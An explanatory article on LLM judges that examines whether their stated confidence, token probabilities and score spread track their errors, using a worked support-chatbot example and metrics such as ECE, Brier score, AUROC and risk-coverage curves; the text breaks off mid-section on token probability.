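# Do LLM Judges Know Where They Are Wrong? Confidence, Score Spread and Judge Error

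## LLM judges, their errors and the idea of reviewing uncertain verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, grades or compares text in place of a human rater. The text usually comes from another language model, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a reply to a customer. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, to supply the reward when they train new models, and to monitor products. Judges make mistakes, but checking every verdict by hand would defeat the purpose of having a judge. Many teams therefore check only the verdicts with the lowest confidence. This saves labour if the low-confidence verdicts are the wrong ones. Whether they are depends on the task, how confidence is measured, and what counts as an error.

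LLM judges spread because the alternatives work poorly at scale. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that human raters can apply subtle criteria but there are never enough of them. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, and an open-ended question often has no single text to match. A language model can read criteria in ordinary prose and adapt when they change. It is cheap compared with a person, but GPT-6 at low reasoning effort still cost Li and colleagues about $12 per thousand judgments. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 study of AI agents in commercial use, 52% of the 31 deployed systems with survey answers on evaluation used model-based evaluation, and 74% had people check outputs.

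### What a judge returns

The simplest judge reads one response and gives it a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which shows the model a question and a response and asks for a step-by-step analysis followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. Some prompts add a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge may lack the knowledge.

Such scores often take fewer distinct values than their scale allows. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 distinct values. When two answers to the same prompt were similar in quality, it gave them the same score about two-thirds of the time.

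A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one or, in some setups, declares a tie. On 7,000 matched pairs, Landesberg found ties in 59.8% of cases when the preference came from separate scores and in 3.9% when the judge compared the two responses directly. Where the scores had tied but the reference label favoured one response, the direct comparison reached 78.5% accuracy. So a tie in scores often reflects the scale and is weak evidence that the model could not tell the responses apart. Scoring and pairwise comparison can also be combined. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested some pairwise judges that scored both responses and picked the one with the higher score, and others that chose from five steps running from "A much better" to "B much better".

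The third form is the rubric, a list of criteria on which the judge gives separate verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, use "met", "unmet" and "cannot assess" for yes-or-no criteria and ordered levels for criteria that are matters of degree. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a system at Meta for evaluating chatbots that answer customers for businesses. Separate judges answer yes or no on points such as invented facts, skipped procedures and missing data, and fixed logical rules combine the answers into one outcome for the conversation. Splitting up a judgment makes it easier to inspect but introduces its own biases. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that a model choosing from a list of score options behaves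 much as it does on a multiple-choice test and tends to prefer options at particular positions.

### Judge error

Judge error is the difference between a judge's verdict and the reference label on the same item, where the reference label is whatever rating the evaluator trusts more. For numerical scores, if *J* is the judge's score and *R* the reference label, the error is

*e* = *J* − *R*,

which statisticians also call the residual. A positive error means the judge was too generous. For a choice between two responses, or a yes-or-no criterion, the error is 0 if verdict and label match and 1 if they do not.

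Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot. An LLM judge scores ten of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10 and states its confidence in each score from 0 to 100. An experienced employee then scores the same replies. The numbers are illustrative.

| Reply | What the chatbot did | Judge | Confidence | Human | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained a password reset | 9 | 97 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | Promised delivery in three days | 9 | 95 | 2 | +7 |
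| 3 | Gave the refund deadline | 8 | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Confirmed a change of order | 8 | 90 | 9 | −1 |
| 5 | Gave the opening hours | 7 | 88 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | Linked to a help page | 7 | 85 | 8 | −1 |
| 7 | Refused a late return, curtly | 5 | 70 | 7 | −2 |
| 8 | Apologised at length for a broken item | 6 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | Asked for an order number before an email address | 4 | 55 | 7 | −3 |
| 10 | Answered half of a two-part question | 5 | 50 | 4 | +1 |

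The judge's average is 6.8 and the human's is 6.7, so a team that compared only the averages would see no problem. But the judge never saw the shop's delivery times, so it could not tell that Reply 2, though fluent and polite, promises three-day delivery to an island that the shop cannot reach in under ten days. Luo and Gao treat this as a normal condition of the work, since the same sentence can be true for one business and false for another, depending on their catalogues, prices and written procedures. Reply 9 is a milder case, because asking for the order number first looks fussy unless you know that the shop's procedure requires it.

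### Where the reference label comes from

Mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions have verifiable answers, so the labels are as reliable as the answer key. Helpfulness, fluency and tone have no such key, so evaluators rely on human ratings. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used summaries that three raters had each scored from 1 to 5, and treated the average score as the truth. Rao and Callison-Burch use the majority label for most yes-or-no criteria. For ordered levels, they average the raters' scores and round to the nearest level, with halves going up. In a set of essays by language learners, 46.8% of the labels were exactly halfway between two levels before rounding. A judge that chose the lower level for one of those essays is counted as wrong because of the rounding rule.

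Another option is to preserve the raters' disagreement by using the distribution of their answers as the label. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) does this with ChaosNLI, in which 100 annotators labelled each of 3,113 sentence pairs by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The judge predicts what share of annotators chose each label. Its error is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, which runs from 0 to 2. If annotators split 60/30/10 and the judge predicts 80/10/10, the error is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.4. A judge that correctly predicts an even split has an error of 0, whereas under majority voting it would have had to guess the label.

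Sometimes the label is the verdict of a stronger model, which is cheaper but adds another source of doubt. Human labels can also be wrong. Luo and Gao report that their human reference needed revision in production, and when judge and human disagree, they allow for correcting the label, rewriting the guideline or improving the judge. Strictly speaking, then, measured judge error is disagreement with a particular label. The distinction matters a good deal on reply 7 but not much on reply 2, where the label is clearly right.

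### Items with more than one defensible rating

Reply 7 refused a late return correctly but curtly. The judge gave it 5 and the human gave it 7. The 5 is reasonable if "helpful" includes tone, and the 7 is reasonable if it means giving the customer the right answer. A single careful rater might accept either score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy, as distinct from ordinary disagreement between raters. It arises when the item lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define the property being rated, as they often don't for toxicity, relevance or helpfulness.

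Most rating tasks force each rater to choose one option, which hides cases where a rater finds more than one option reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a "response set", in which the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. Suppose 60% of raters label a comment "not toxic" and 40% label it "toxic" when they must choose. If every rater sees only one defensible answer, 40% would accept "toxic". But the same 60/40 result could occur if 45% accept only "not toxic", 25% accept only "toxic", and the remaining 30% accept both and split evenly when forced to choose. In that case, 55% would accept "toxic". A moderator who removes anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would keep the comment in the first case and delete it in the second.

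Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the task tells raters what to do when several options fit, for example by offering a clearly defined "maybe". The practical effect can be large, because models and people resolve such cases differently when forced to pick one option. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that the standard validation method picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those their method picked. The same problem affects any test of a confidence signal. If the label is one of two acceptable ratings and the judge gives the other, the test records an error that no signal could be expected to predict.

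Lail separates two kinds of uncertainty. Ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, is real disagreement among the people the judge stands in for. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is the judge's lack of knowledge about those people's ratings. Collecting more labels reduces only ignorance.

### The signals available without a label

Reference labels are expensive, so on most items a team has only the judge's output to go on. It can draw six signals from that output, or from further runs:

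- Stated confidence is the number the judge writes when the prompt asks how likely its verdict is to be right.
- Token probability is the probability the model assigned to its verdict while generating it, for instance to the digit 4 among the digits 1 to 5.
- A stated interval is a range that the judge gives around its score, such as 5 to 9 around a 7, with a wide range taken as doubt.
- Margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores among the candidates for one prompt.
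- Spread over samples is the variation in the verdict when the same judge runs again, perhaps with a reworded prompt or with the two responses in reverse order.
- Disagreement with other judges is the variation across different models on the same item.

These confidence measures differ in price and availability. Stated confidence adds a few words to the output, while token probabilities are available only where the provider exposes them. Radharapu and colleagues measured agreement by sampling ten verdicts per item, which multiplies the price by ten. The margin between scores can be nearly useless when scores are coarse. With four candidates per prompt, Landesberg found that the top score tied with at least one other 99% of the time. Intervals can be stated by the judge or, as in Sheng and colleagues' work, computed by a statistical procedure fitted to items with known human ratings.

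Reply 2 could look safe on each of these signals. Without the delivery times, the judge may well give it a 9 on all ten runs, and a second judge with the same prompt lacks the same information.

### The review pipeline and its premise

The usual way to use such a signal has four steps.

1. The judge gives a verdict on every item, and the team records an uncertainty signal beside each one.
2. The team ranks the items from most to least uncertain.
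3. People label the top share of the ranking, as large as the budget allows, and their labels replace the judge's verdicts.
4. The judge's verdicts on all other items stand.

Some teams set a threshold for review instead of a share of items to review, and some send the uncertain items to a stronger model before a person sees them. Li and colleagues tested a version of this with JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a probability for each allowed label, and used the largest probability as its confidence. Their system accepted JEV's confident verdicts and sent the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses not used to set the threshold, it sent 31% to GPT-6, cost 41% as much as sending everything there, and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone.

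Reviewing the most uncertain verdicts works when the size of the error tends to grow with uncertainty. If *u* is the uncertainty signal and *e* is the error, the expected size of the error, E[|*e*| given *u*], has to rise as *u* rises. Only the order matters for choosing what to review, so a judge whose confidence is too high on all its verdicts (poor calibration) can still be useful if it assigns lower confidence to its wrong verdicts than to its right ones (good discrimination).

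In the support example, using the judge's confidence to choose which replies to review works slightly worse than choosing at random, because the judge made a large error with high confidence on reply 2. Among the other nine replies, lower confidence does go with larger errors. The five with confidence of 85 or more have an average absolute error of 0.4, and the four below 85 have 1.5. If the team can review three replies and picks those with the lowest confidence (8, 9 and 10), it removes 4 of the 15 points of absolute error in the table. Three replies picked at random would remove 4.5 on average, and the best choice, replies 2, 7 and 9, would remove 12.

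The team would also have trouble finding this out, because it has human scores only for the replies it reviewed. The judge's scores were off by 1.3 points on average for those replies and by 1.6 for the ones the team accepted. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the same warning about models that report confidence in their own answers. Auditing mostly the low-confidence answers can under-represent the errors among the confident ones. They instead sample at random within each band of confidence and weight the results by the size of the band, which gives a valid estimate of overall accuracy even when the confidence figures are badly off. Similarly, in the case studies behind *Measuring Agents in Production*, the teams that used LLM judges sent low-confidence cases to experts and also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

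Evidence is mixed on whether models make more errors when they are less confident. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge decided which of two stories was closer to a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with human annotators 92.8% of the time on the 69 cases it rated 5, and roughly at chance on those it rated 2 or 3. Li and colleagues found that JEV's confidence was less effective at identifying its errors when the worse response was the more elaborately written one. When Lail had a model predict the rolls of dice whose true bias was known, its errors were, if anything, slightly larger where its stated confidence was higher.

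## How to measure whether confidence tracks error

Researchers measure the link between confidence and error in several ways, and a judge can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose two judges each give 1,000 verdicts and are right on 800. Judge A states 80% confidence every time. Judge B states 99% when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. Judge A's confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help a reviewer choose which verdicts to check. Judge B is far too confident when it is wrong, but a reviewer who reads only the verdicts marked 95% will find all 200 errors and no correct verdicts.

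| Measure | Question it answers | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Does stated confidence match the share of correct verdicts? | 0 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | How far is stated confidence from the actual outcomes? | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | How often does a correct verdict have higher confidence than a wrong one? | 0.5 | 1 |
| Risk at 80% coverage | If people review the least confident fifth, what share of the rest is wrong? | 20% | 0% |
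| Rank correlation | Do larger errors come with lower confidence? | undefined | 1 |

Lower is better for ECE, the Brier score and risk.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts *N* verdicts into bins by confidence. In each bin *m*, the evaluator compares the average confidence with the share of correct verdicts, then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts *n*ₘ:

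ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|.

All of Judge A's verdicts fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.8, so its ECE is zero. With separate bins for 95% and 99%, Judge B's ECE is 0.8 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.95| = 0.198. The common choice of ten equally wide bins puts both values in the top bin and gives 0.182 for the same verdicts. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn about this sensitivity to bins in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They also point out that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by stating its overall accuracy on every item, as Judge A does. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE for this reason.

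The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)².

It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets its best expected score by stating its real chance of being right. If that chance is *q*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

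which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

The Brier score puts Judge A slightly ahead of Judge B, so it is a poor guide to which judge's confidence can show which verdicts to review. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. It equals miscalibration, minus resolution (the credit for separating right verdicts from wrong ones), plus uncertainty, which depends only on overall accuracy. Lower is better. Judge A scores 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and Judge B scores 0.18 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.18, because its penalty for miscalibration is slightly larger than its credit for perfect separation.

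ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time and scored almost the same, so well-chosen confidence was worth about as much as 12 points of accuracy.

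Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing among four options and always stating 25%. A perfectly calibrated model can also do worse than this, since one that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25. But Flash-Lite scored above 0.25, which is the highest expected score a perfectly calibrated model can have, so its stated confidence was misleading.

### AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

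AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If *c*⁺ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct verdict and *c*⁻ that of a randomly chosen wrong one, then

AUROC = P(*c*⁺ > *c*⁻) + ½ P(*c*⁺ = *c*⁻).

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. You draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of bets you win, with a tie counted as half a win. Every draw is a tie with Judge A, so its AUROC is 0.5, while you win every bet with Judge B, so its AUROC is 1.

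Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That objection is fair when a person or program acts on the confidence score itself, for example by trusting any verdict above 90%. But a team that only ranks verdicts for review needs a good AUROC more than a low ECE. Studies of judges do not always report AUROC. For example, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 14 judges on five standard calibration measures, none of which isolates ranking.

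The risk-coverage curve shows what a ranking would do in a review pipeline. The evaluator ranks the verdicts by confidence, accepts the top share *c* (the coverage), and calculates

risk(*c*) = wrong verdicts accepted / all verdicts accepted.

Repeating this for every *c* gives the curve. Judge A's risk is 20% at any coverage, because choosing among tied verdicts is the same as choosing at random. Judge B's risk is zero up to 80% coverage and then rises to 20% at full coverage. If people review 100 of the 1,000 verdicts, they catch about 20 errors from Judge A and 100 from Judge B.

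Judge B's ranking is the best possible. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses this best case as a benchmark. For a judge with overall accuracy *a*, a perfect ranking gives 100% accuracy up to coverage *a* and accuracy *a*/*c* at any higher coverage *c*. The gap between a judge's curve and this best-case curve is the accuracy that a better ranking could add at each coverage.

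AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct verdicts accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models are equally accurate, one has the better ROC curve throughout if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. The risk-coverage curve has the practical advantage of showing what share of items would need review, and so the cost.

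Summarising the risk-coverage curve by its area causes a problem. At low coverage the risk is a fraction of very few verdicts, so one confident error near the top of the ranking can dominate the result. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes plotting the share of *all* items that are both accepted and wrong. The area under that curve, called AUGRC, is

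AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

The last term is the penalty for making errors at all, and the term before it is the penalty for ranking them badly. Judge A's total is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, and Judge B's is 0 + 0.02 = 0.02.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration uses labelled items to convert stated confidence into a more accurate probability. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose Judge A had stated 95% confidence on every item and still been right on 80%. Either method would replace 95% with 80% and bring the ECE to zero. The confidence would still be the same on every verdict, so the AUROC would stay at 0.5.

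In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that any strictly increasing conversion of confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because it preserves the order of every pair of scores, including ties. They also ran 448 tests with eight judges, fitting a conversion on one task and applying it to another. Temperature scaling, a one-parameter relative of Platt scaling, lowered the average ECE from 0.393 to 0.281, while the AUROC stayed at 0.611.

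Isotonic regression gave an AUROC of 0.589 in the same tests, because it fits a step function, and each flat step turns different confidence values into ties. It can't rank a correct verdict above a wrong one that originally had higher confidence. Platt scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if its slope is positive, since a negative slope would reverse it.

Improving how confidence ranks the items requires new information about each item. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests of this on image classifiers, temperature scaling improved the ECE but barely moved the accuracy-coverage curve towards the ideal. Averaging five separately trained networks moved the curve the most.

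A judge can have both good calibration and good discrimination, and *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* calls it a misconception that a team must choose between them. For example, converting Judge B's 99% to 100% and its 95% to 0% brings its ECE to zero and leaves its AUROC at 1. Recalibration also changes which verdicts pass a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab accepted only verdicts with confidence of at least 0.5, Platt scaling cut coverage from 74% to 37% and raised the expected cost of decisions from 0.507 to 0.728. The ranking was no better, and many usable verdicts had dropped below the threshold.

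### Rank correlation for numerical scores

When a judge gives scores from 1 to 10, its errors differ in size. The usual measure is then Spearman's rank correlation. The evaluator ranks the items by uncertainty *u* and again by the absolute error |*e*|, and computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks:

ρ = corr(rank(*u*), rank(|*e*|)).

A value of 1 means that errors grow in the same order as the uncertainty, and 0 means that errors tend neither to rise nor to fall as uncertainty grows. Some papers, such as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), use squared errors, which have the same ranks as absolute errors. Like AUROC, the measure does not change under any rescaling that preserves the order.

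Rank correlation can understate a large error because it uses only ranks. In the support chatbot example, using uncertainty to choose which replies to review worked worse than choosing at random, even though the rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error is 0.22, which looks like a weak but usable signal. The 7-point error on reply 2, the impossible delivery promise, ranks just one place above the 3-point error on reply 9, so the ranks greatly understate how much larger it is. The ordinary correlation, which uses the actual values, is −0.06. Without reply 2, the rank correlation would be 0.57.

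A version of the risk-coverage curve avoids this problem. The evaluator removes the most uncertain items one by one and plots the average absolute error of those that remain. In the example, removing the three least confident replies raises the average error, so the curve rises when it should fall. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) compared four measures on synthetic data and on estimating depth from pairs of images. It advises against Spearman's correlation and prefers AUSE, the area between this curve and the one produced by removing the largest errors first.

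### The highest correlation a judge could reach

People often read a low correlation as proof that a judge has little idea where it is wrong. But even perfect self-knowledge can produce a low correlation. Let *E* be 1 if a verdict is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *p* be the item's true probability of error. Suppose the judge knows *p* exactly and reports it as its uncertainty. Among items with the same *p*, the average of *E* is *p*, so the average of *p* × *E* over all items equals the average of *p*². It follows that

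cov(*p*, *E*) = mean(*p*²) − mean(*p*)² = var(*p*)

and

corr(*p*, *E*) = var(*p*) / (sd(*p*) × sd(*E*)) = sd(*p*) / sd(*E*).

If the judge is wrong on 20% of items, sd(*E*) is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. If the error probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.1, their correlation with *E* is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. No signal based on the same information can have a higher correlation with *E*.

*A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* (So and Sham, 2010) describes the same limit for medical risk. The square of the limit equals the difference in average risk between people who get a disease and people who do not. For the judge, that difference is 0.0625, so it would report an average error probability of 25% on the verdicts it got wrong and about 19% on the ones it got right.

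For an imperfect signal *u* the correlation has two factors:

corr(*u*, *E*) = corr(*u*, *p*) × sd(*p*) / sd(*E*).

One factor is how closely the signal follows the true risk, and the other is how much the risk varies between items. An observed correlation of 0.2 could come from a judge whose signal follows the risk closely, with corr(*u*, *p*) = 0.8, on items of similar difficulty. It could also come from a judge whose signal follows the risk poorly, with corr(*u*, *p*) = 0.27, on items that vary enough in difficulty to allow a correlation of up to 0.75. A better signal would help the second judge but would hardly help the first. A report that gives a weak correlation should state which case applies, or that this is unknown.

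Review can still be useful when the ceiling is low. Suppose half the items have an error probability of 0.1 and half have 0.3, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as above. Reviewing the riskier half catches 75% of the errors, compared with 50% for a random half.

AUROC has a similar limit because it depends on how the true risks are distributed as well as on how accurate the scores are. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores equalled their true risks. The AUROC was 0.67 when the true risks followed a bell curve, 0.83 when they were spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 0.93 when most were near 0 or 1. Narrowing the bell curve to between 0.25 and 0.75 lowered the AUROC to 0.58, although the scores were still perfect.

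For numerical errors, even correct uncertainties correlate imperfectly with error size, because a large uncertainty makes a large error more likely but often comes with a small one. In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) drew random errors whose typical size matched the stated uncertainty exactly. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error size was only 0.55, and it fell to 0.31 when the largest uncertainty was three times the smallest, a range they considered realistic for chemistry. They suggest simulating errors from the stated uncertainties, typically 1,000 times, to find the correlation to expect if those uncertainties were right. Their models of a chemical property had observed correlations of 0.10 to 0.14, which are far below 1 but more than half of the expected 0.18 to 0.21.

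That simulation assumes the stated uncertainties are correct, so a judge that states nearly the same uncertainty everywhere will also get a low expected value. A stricter check is to test whether a separate model can predict the errors better than the judge's own confidence does. If it can, Rabanser and Papernot argue, the confidence is missing something that could be known. If no other model does better, the remaining errors may be unpredictable from the information available. More information can make errors easier to predict, though, as the shop's delivery times would for reply 2.

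### Bins and mixed tasks

Averaging items before correlating them makes a signal look far stronger. An evaluator could put items with error probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 in separate bins and plot each bin's average uncertainty against its error rate. With enough items, the two points would lie on a perfect rising line, even though the correlation across single items is 0.25. Rasmussen and colleagues raised the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.99 by averaging 100 errors at each level of uncertainty. A binned correlation shows that average risk rises with uncertainty, but not how well a reviewer could pick out individual errors, so it should not replace the item-level correlation.

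Pooling easy and hard tasks can also inflate the result. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of spelling checks and always states 95% confidence, and is right on 65% of legal questions and always states 70%. Its confidence is constant within each task, so its AUROC is 0.5 on each. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of both, the AUROC rises to 0.73 because errors are more common on the legal questions, where confidence is lower. That difference in confidence would help a team divide reviews between the two tasks, but not choose which legal questions to review, so a report should give the AUROC for each task alongside the pooled figure.

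### A validity screen for confidence signals

Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, proposes a check to run before computing any of these measures. The idea comes from personality tests, where psychologists look for people who answered "true" to everything before they interpret the scores. The screen counts high-confidence and low-confidence answers among the correct and the incorrect ones, and looks for three patterns:

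- the model keeps high confidence on at least 95% of its errors;
- it has low confidence on at least half of its correct answers;
- it has low confidence more often on correct answers than on errors.

A signal is Invalid if it shows one of these patterns clearly enough to rule out chance. It is Valid if it shows none of them and its confidence is measurably higher on correct answers. Most other cases are Indeterminate.

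Cacioli gave 20 models 452 two-choice questions and asked after each answer whether the model wanted to keep or withdraw it. The resulting confidence signal was Valid for 15 models, Indeterminate for four and Invalid for DeepSeek-R1, which withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Among the Indeterminate models, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers and Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking kept 26 of 27, but these were too few errors to classify either model firmly. The other two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, showed no detectable link between withdrawing an answer and being wrong. The models were rating their own answers, not other models' outputs, but the same counts of kept and withdrawn answers work for a judge's verdicts.

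The number of errors limits what such a test can show, and accurate judges make few. To establish that a model is confident about nearly everything, the screen needs 35 errors if the model keeps all of them and 139 if it keeps 95%. A judge with 95% accuracy would need 700 to 2,780 labelled items to make that many errors. When Cacioli repeated the screen on random halves of the questions, only 6 of the 20 models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Afrin and Shihab had just 24 test items per task, so they interpret their binned calibration figures only as averages over many tests.

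For confidence stated from 0 to 100, the result depends on where the evaluator draws the line between high and low. Cacioli analysed 33 models on up to 1,500 exam questions each. The median model stated a confidence of 90 or more on 91% of its questions. With the line at 50, 24 of the 33 signals were Invalid because almost no answers fell below it, whereas 28 or 29 were Valid with the line between 90 and 95. A team that reviews only answers below 50 would therefore review almost nothing, even though the average AUROC of 0.697 shows that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

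Splitting at each model's median doesn't solve this, because so many values are tied there. Counting the ties as low instead of high changed the result from 31 Valid models to 28 Invalid models. Ties also make it harder to choose which answers to review. Gemma 3 1B stated a confidence of exactly 100 on 96% of questions, so a team reviewing its least confident tenth would have to pick more than half of that tenth at random.

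Software can also insert confidence values the model never gave. For GPT-oss-120B, 980 of 1,500 values were a default of 50 that the program filled in when it found no number. In an earlier version of the study, DeepSeek-R1 appeared more confident when wrong because the software had recorded 71 refusals to answer as confident errors. Cacioli now leaves such cases out and reports how many there were. *ConfidenceBench* counts a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, since leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a test of whether confidence tracks error should use only values the model gave.

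A model can be rated Valid even if its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B was rated Valid with the threshold at 95, although its AUROC was 0.505, barely better than chance. Cacioli also chose parts of the procedure using the same data, so the results describe these models but do not yet validate the screen. Results on one kind of confidence also did not predict results on another. Across the 20 models, the strength of the link between withdrawing an answer and being wrong had a rank correlation of −0.07 with the AUROC of stated confidence on the exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, the only model rated Invalid on the keep-or-withdraw test, had an AUROC of 0.77 when it stated its confidence as a number. A team therefore has to test a judge's confidence with the prompt, task and threshold it will use.

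## What judges say about their own confidence

Stated confidence and token probability both come with the same call as the verdict, so neither needs an extra call. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that conflict over which signal is better, and shows that which one does better can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers. In the studies of judges, stated confidence is usually closer to actual accuracy, but neither signal is consistently better at identifying wrong verdicts.

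### Stated confidence

Tian and colleagues asked judges for a verdict, a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation, in that order. A model that doesn't reason beforehand therefore has to give its confidence score before writing any analysis of the two responses.

A model's stated confidence may not mean anything, since the model could write "90" just because people tend to write it in similar places. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the number inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered trivia questions, then saw each question again with its answer and chose a confidence category. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.71. The researchers found that the model had already assessed the answer by the line break right after it, before it had to give a rating. Altering the model's internal activations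 at that line break raised or lowered its stated confidence. When the researchers copied in activations from a low-confidence question, a high confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

The activations after the answer explained a substantial share of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. So stated confidence could flag an answer as doubtful even when its token probabilities were high. But the models in this study rated their confidence in their own short answers to questions with one correct answer, and rating confidence in a verdict on someone else's text may work differently.

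A model also loses detail when it turns its assessment into a number. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of all confidence ratings. A scale of 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better, after allowing for differences in accuracy. The models still preferred round numbers when the range was unusual.

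The general level of confidence is easier to change. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) had ten models judge whether 2,700 texts were faithful to their sources, and tested the effect of warning them that the judge had been consistently overconfident in past evaluations. The warning alone lowered calibration error by 4.5 percentage points for five older models, such as GPT-4o, and by 3.6 points for five newer ones, such as GPT-5.4. Asking the judge to argue both sides before deciding barely affected calibration, though it made the judge use more of the scale. Using both methods together lowered balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts) by 1.8 points for the older models and raised it by 0.7 points for the newer ones.

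A warning like this may just lower all the confidence scores, much as Platt scaling would. None of Hsiao's measures shows directly whether the wrong verdicts moved further down the ranking than the right ones, which is the change that would improve a review queue.

### Token probability and saturation

To read token probability for a choice between A and B, an evaluator takes the raw scores *l* that the model assigned to the two tokens and converts them:

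*p*(A) = exp(*l*ᴬ) / (exp(*l*ᴬ) + exp(*l*ᴮ)).

The confidence is the larger of *p*(A) and *p*(B). One advantage is that it can take any value between 0.5 and 1, so it doesn't cluster on round numbers. Another is that the two probabilities should be close if the model is still undecided when it reaches the verdict.

Most judges are no longer undecided at that point, because they write their reasoning first. If *x* is the item, *r* the reasoning and *v* the verdict, then the overall probability of a verdict is

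P(*v* given *x*) = Σᵣ P(*r* given *x*) × P(*v* given *x* and *r*).

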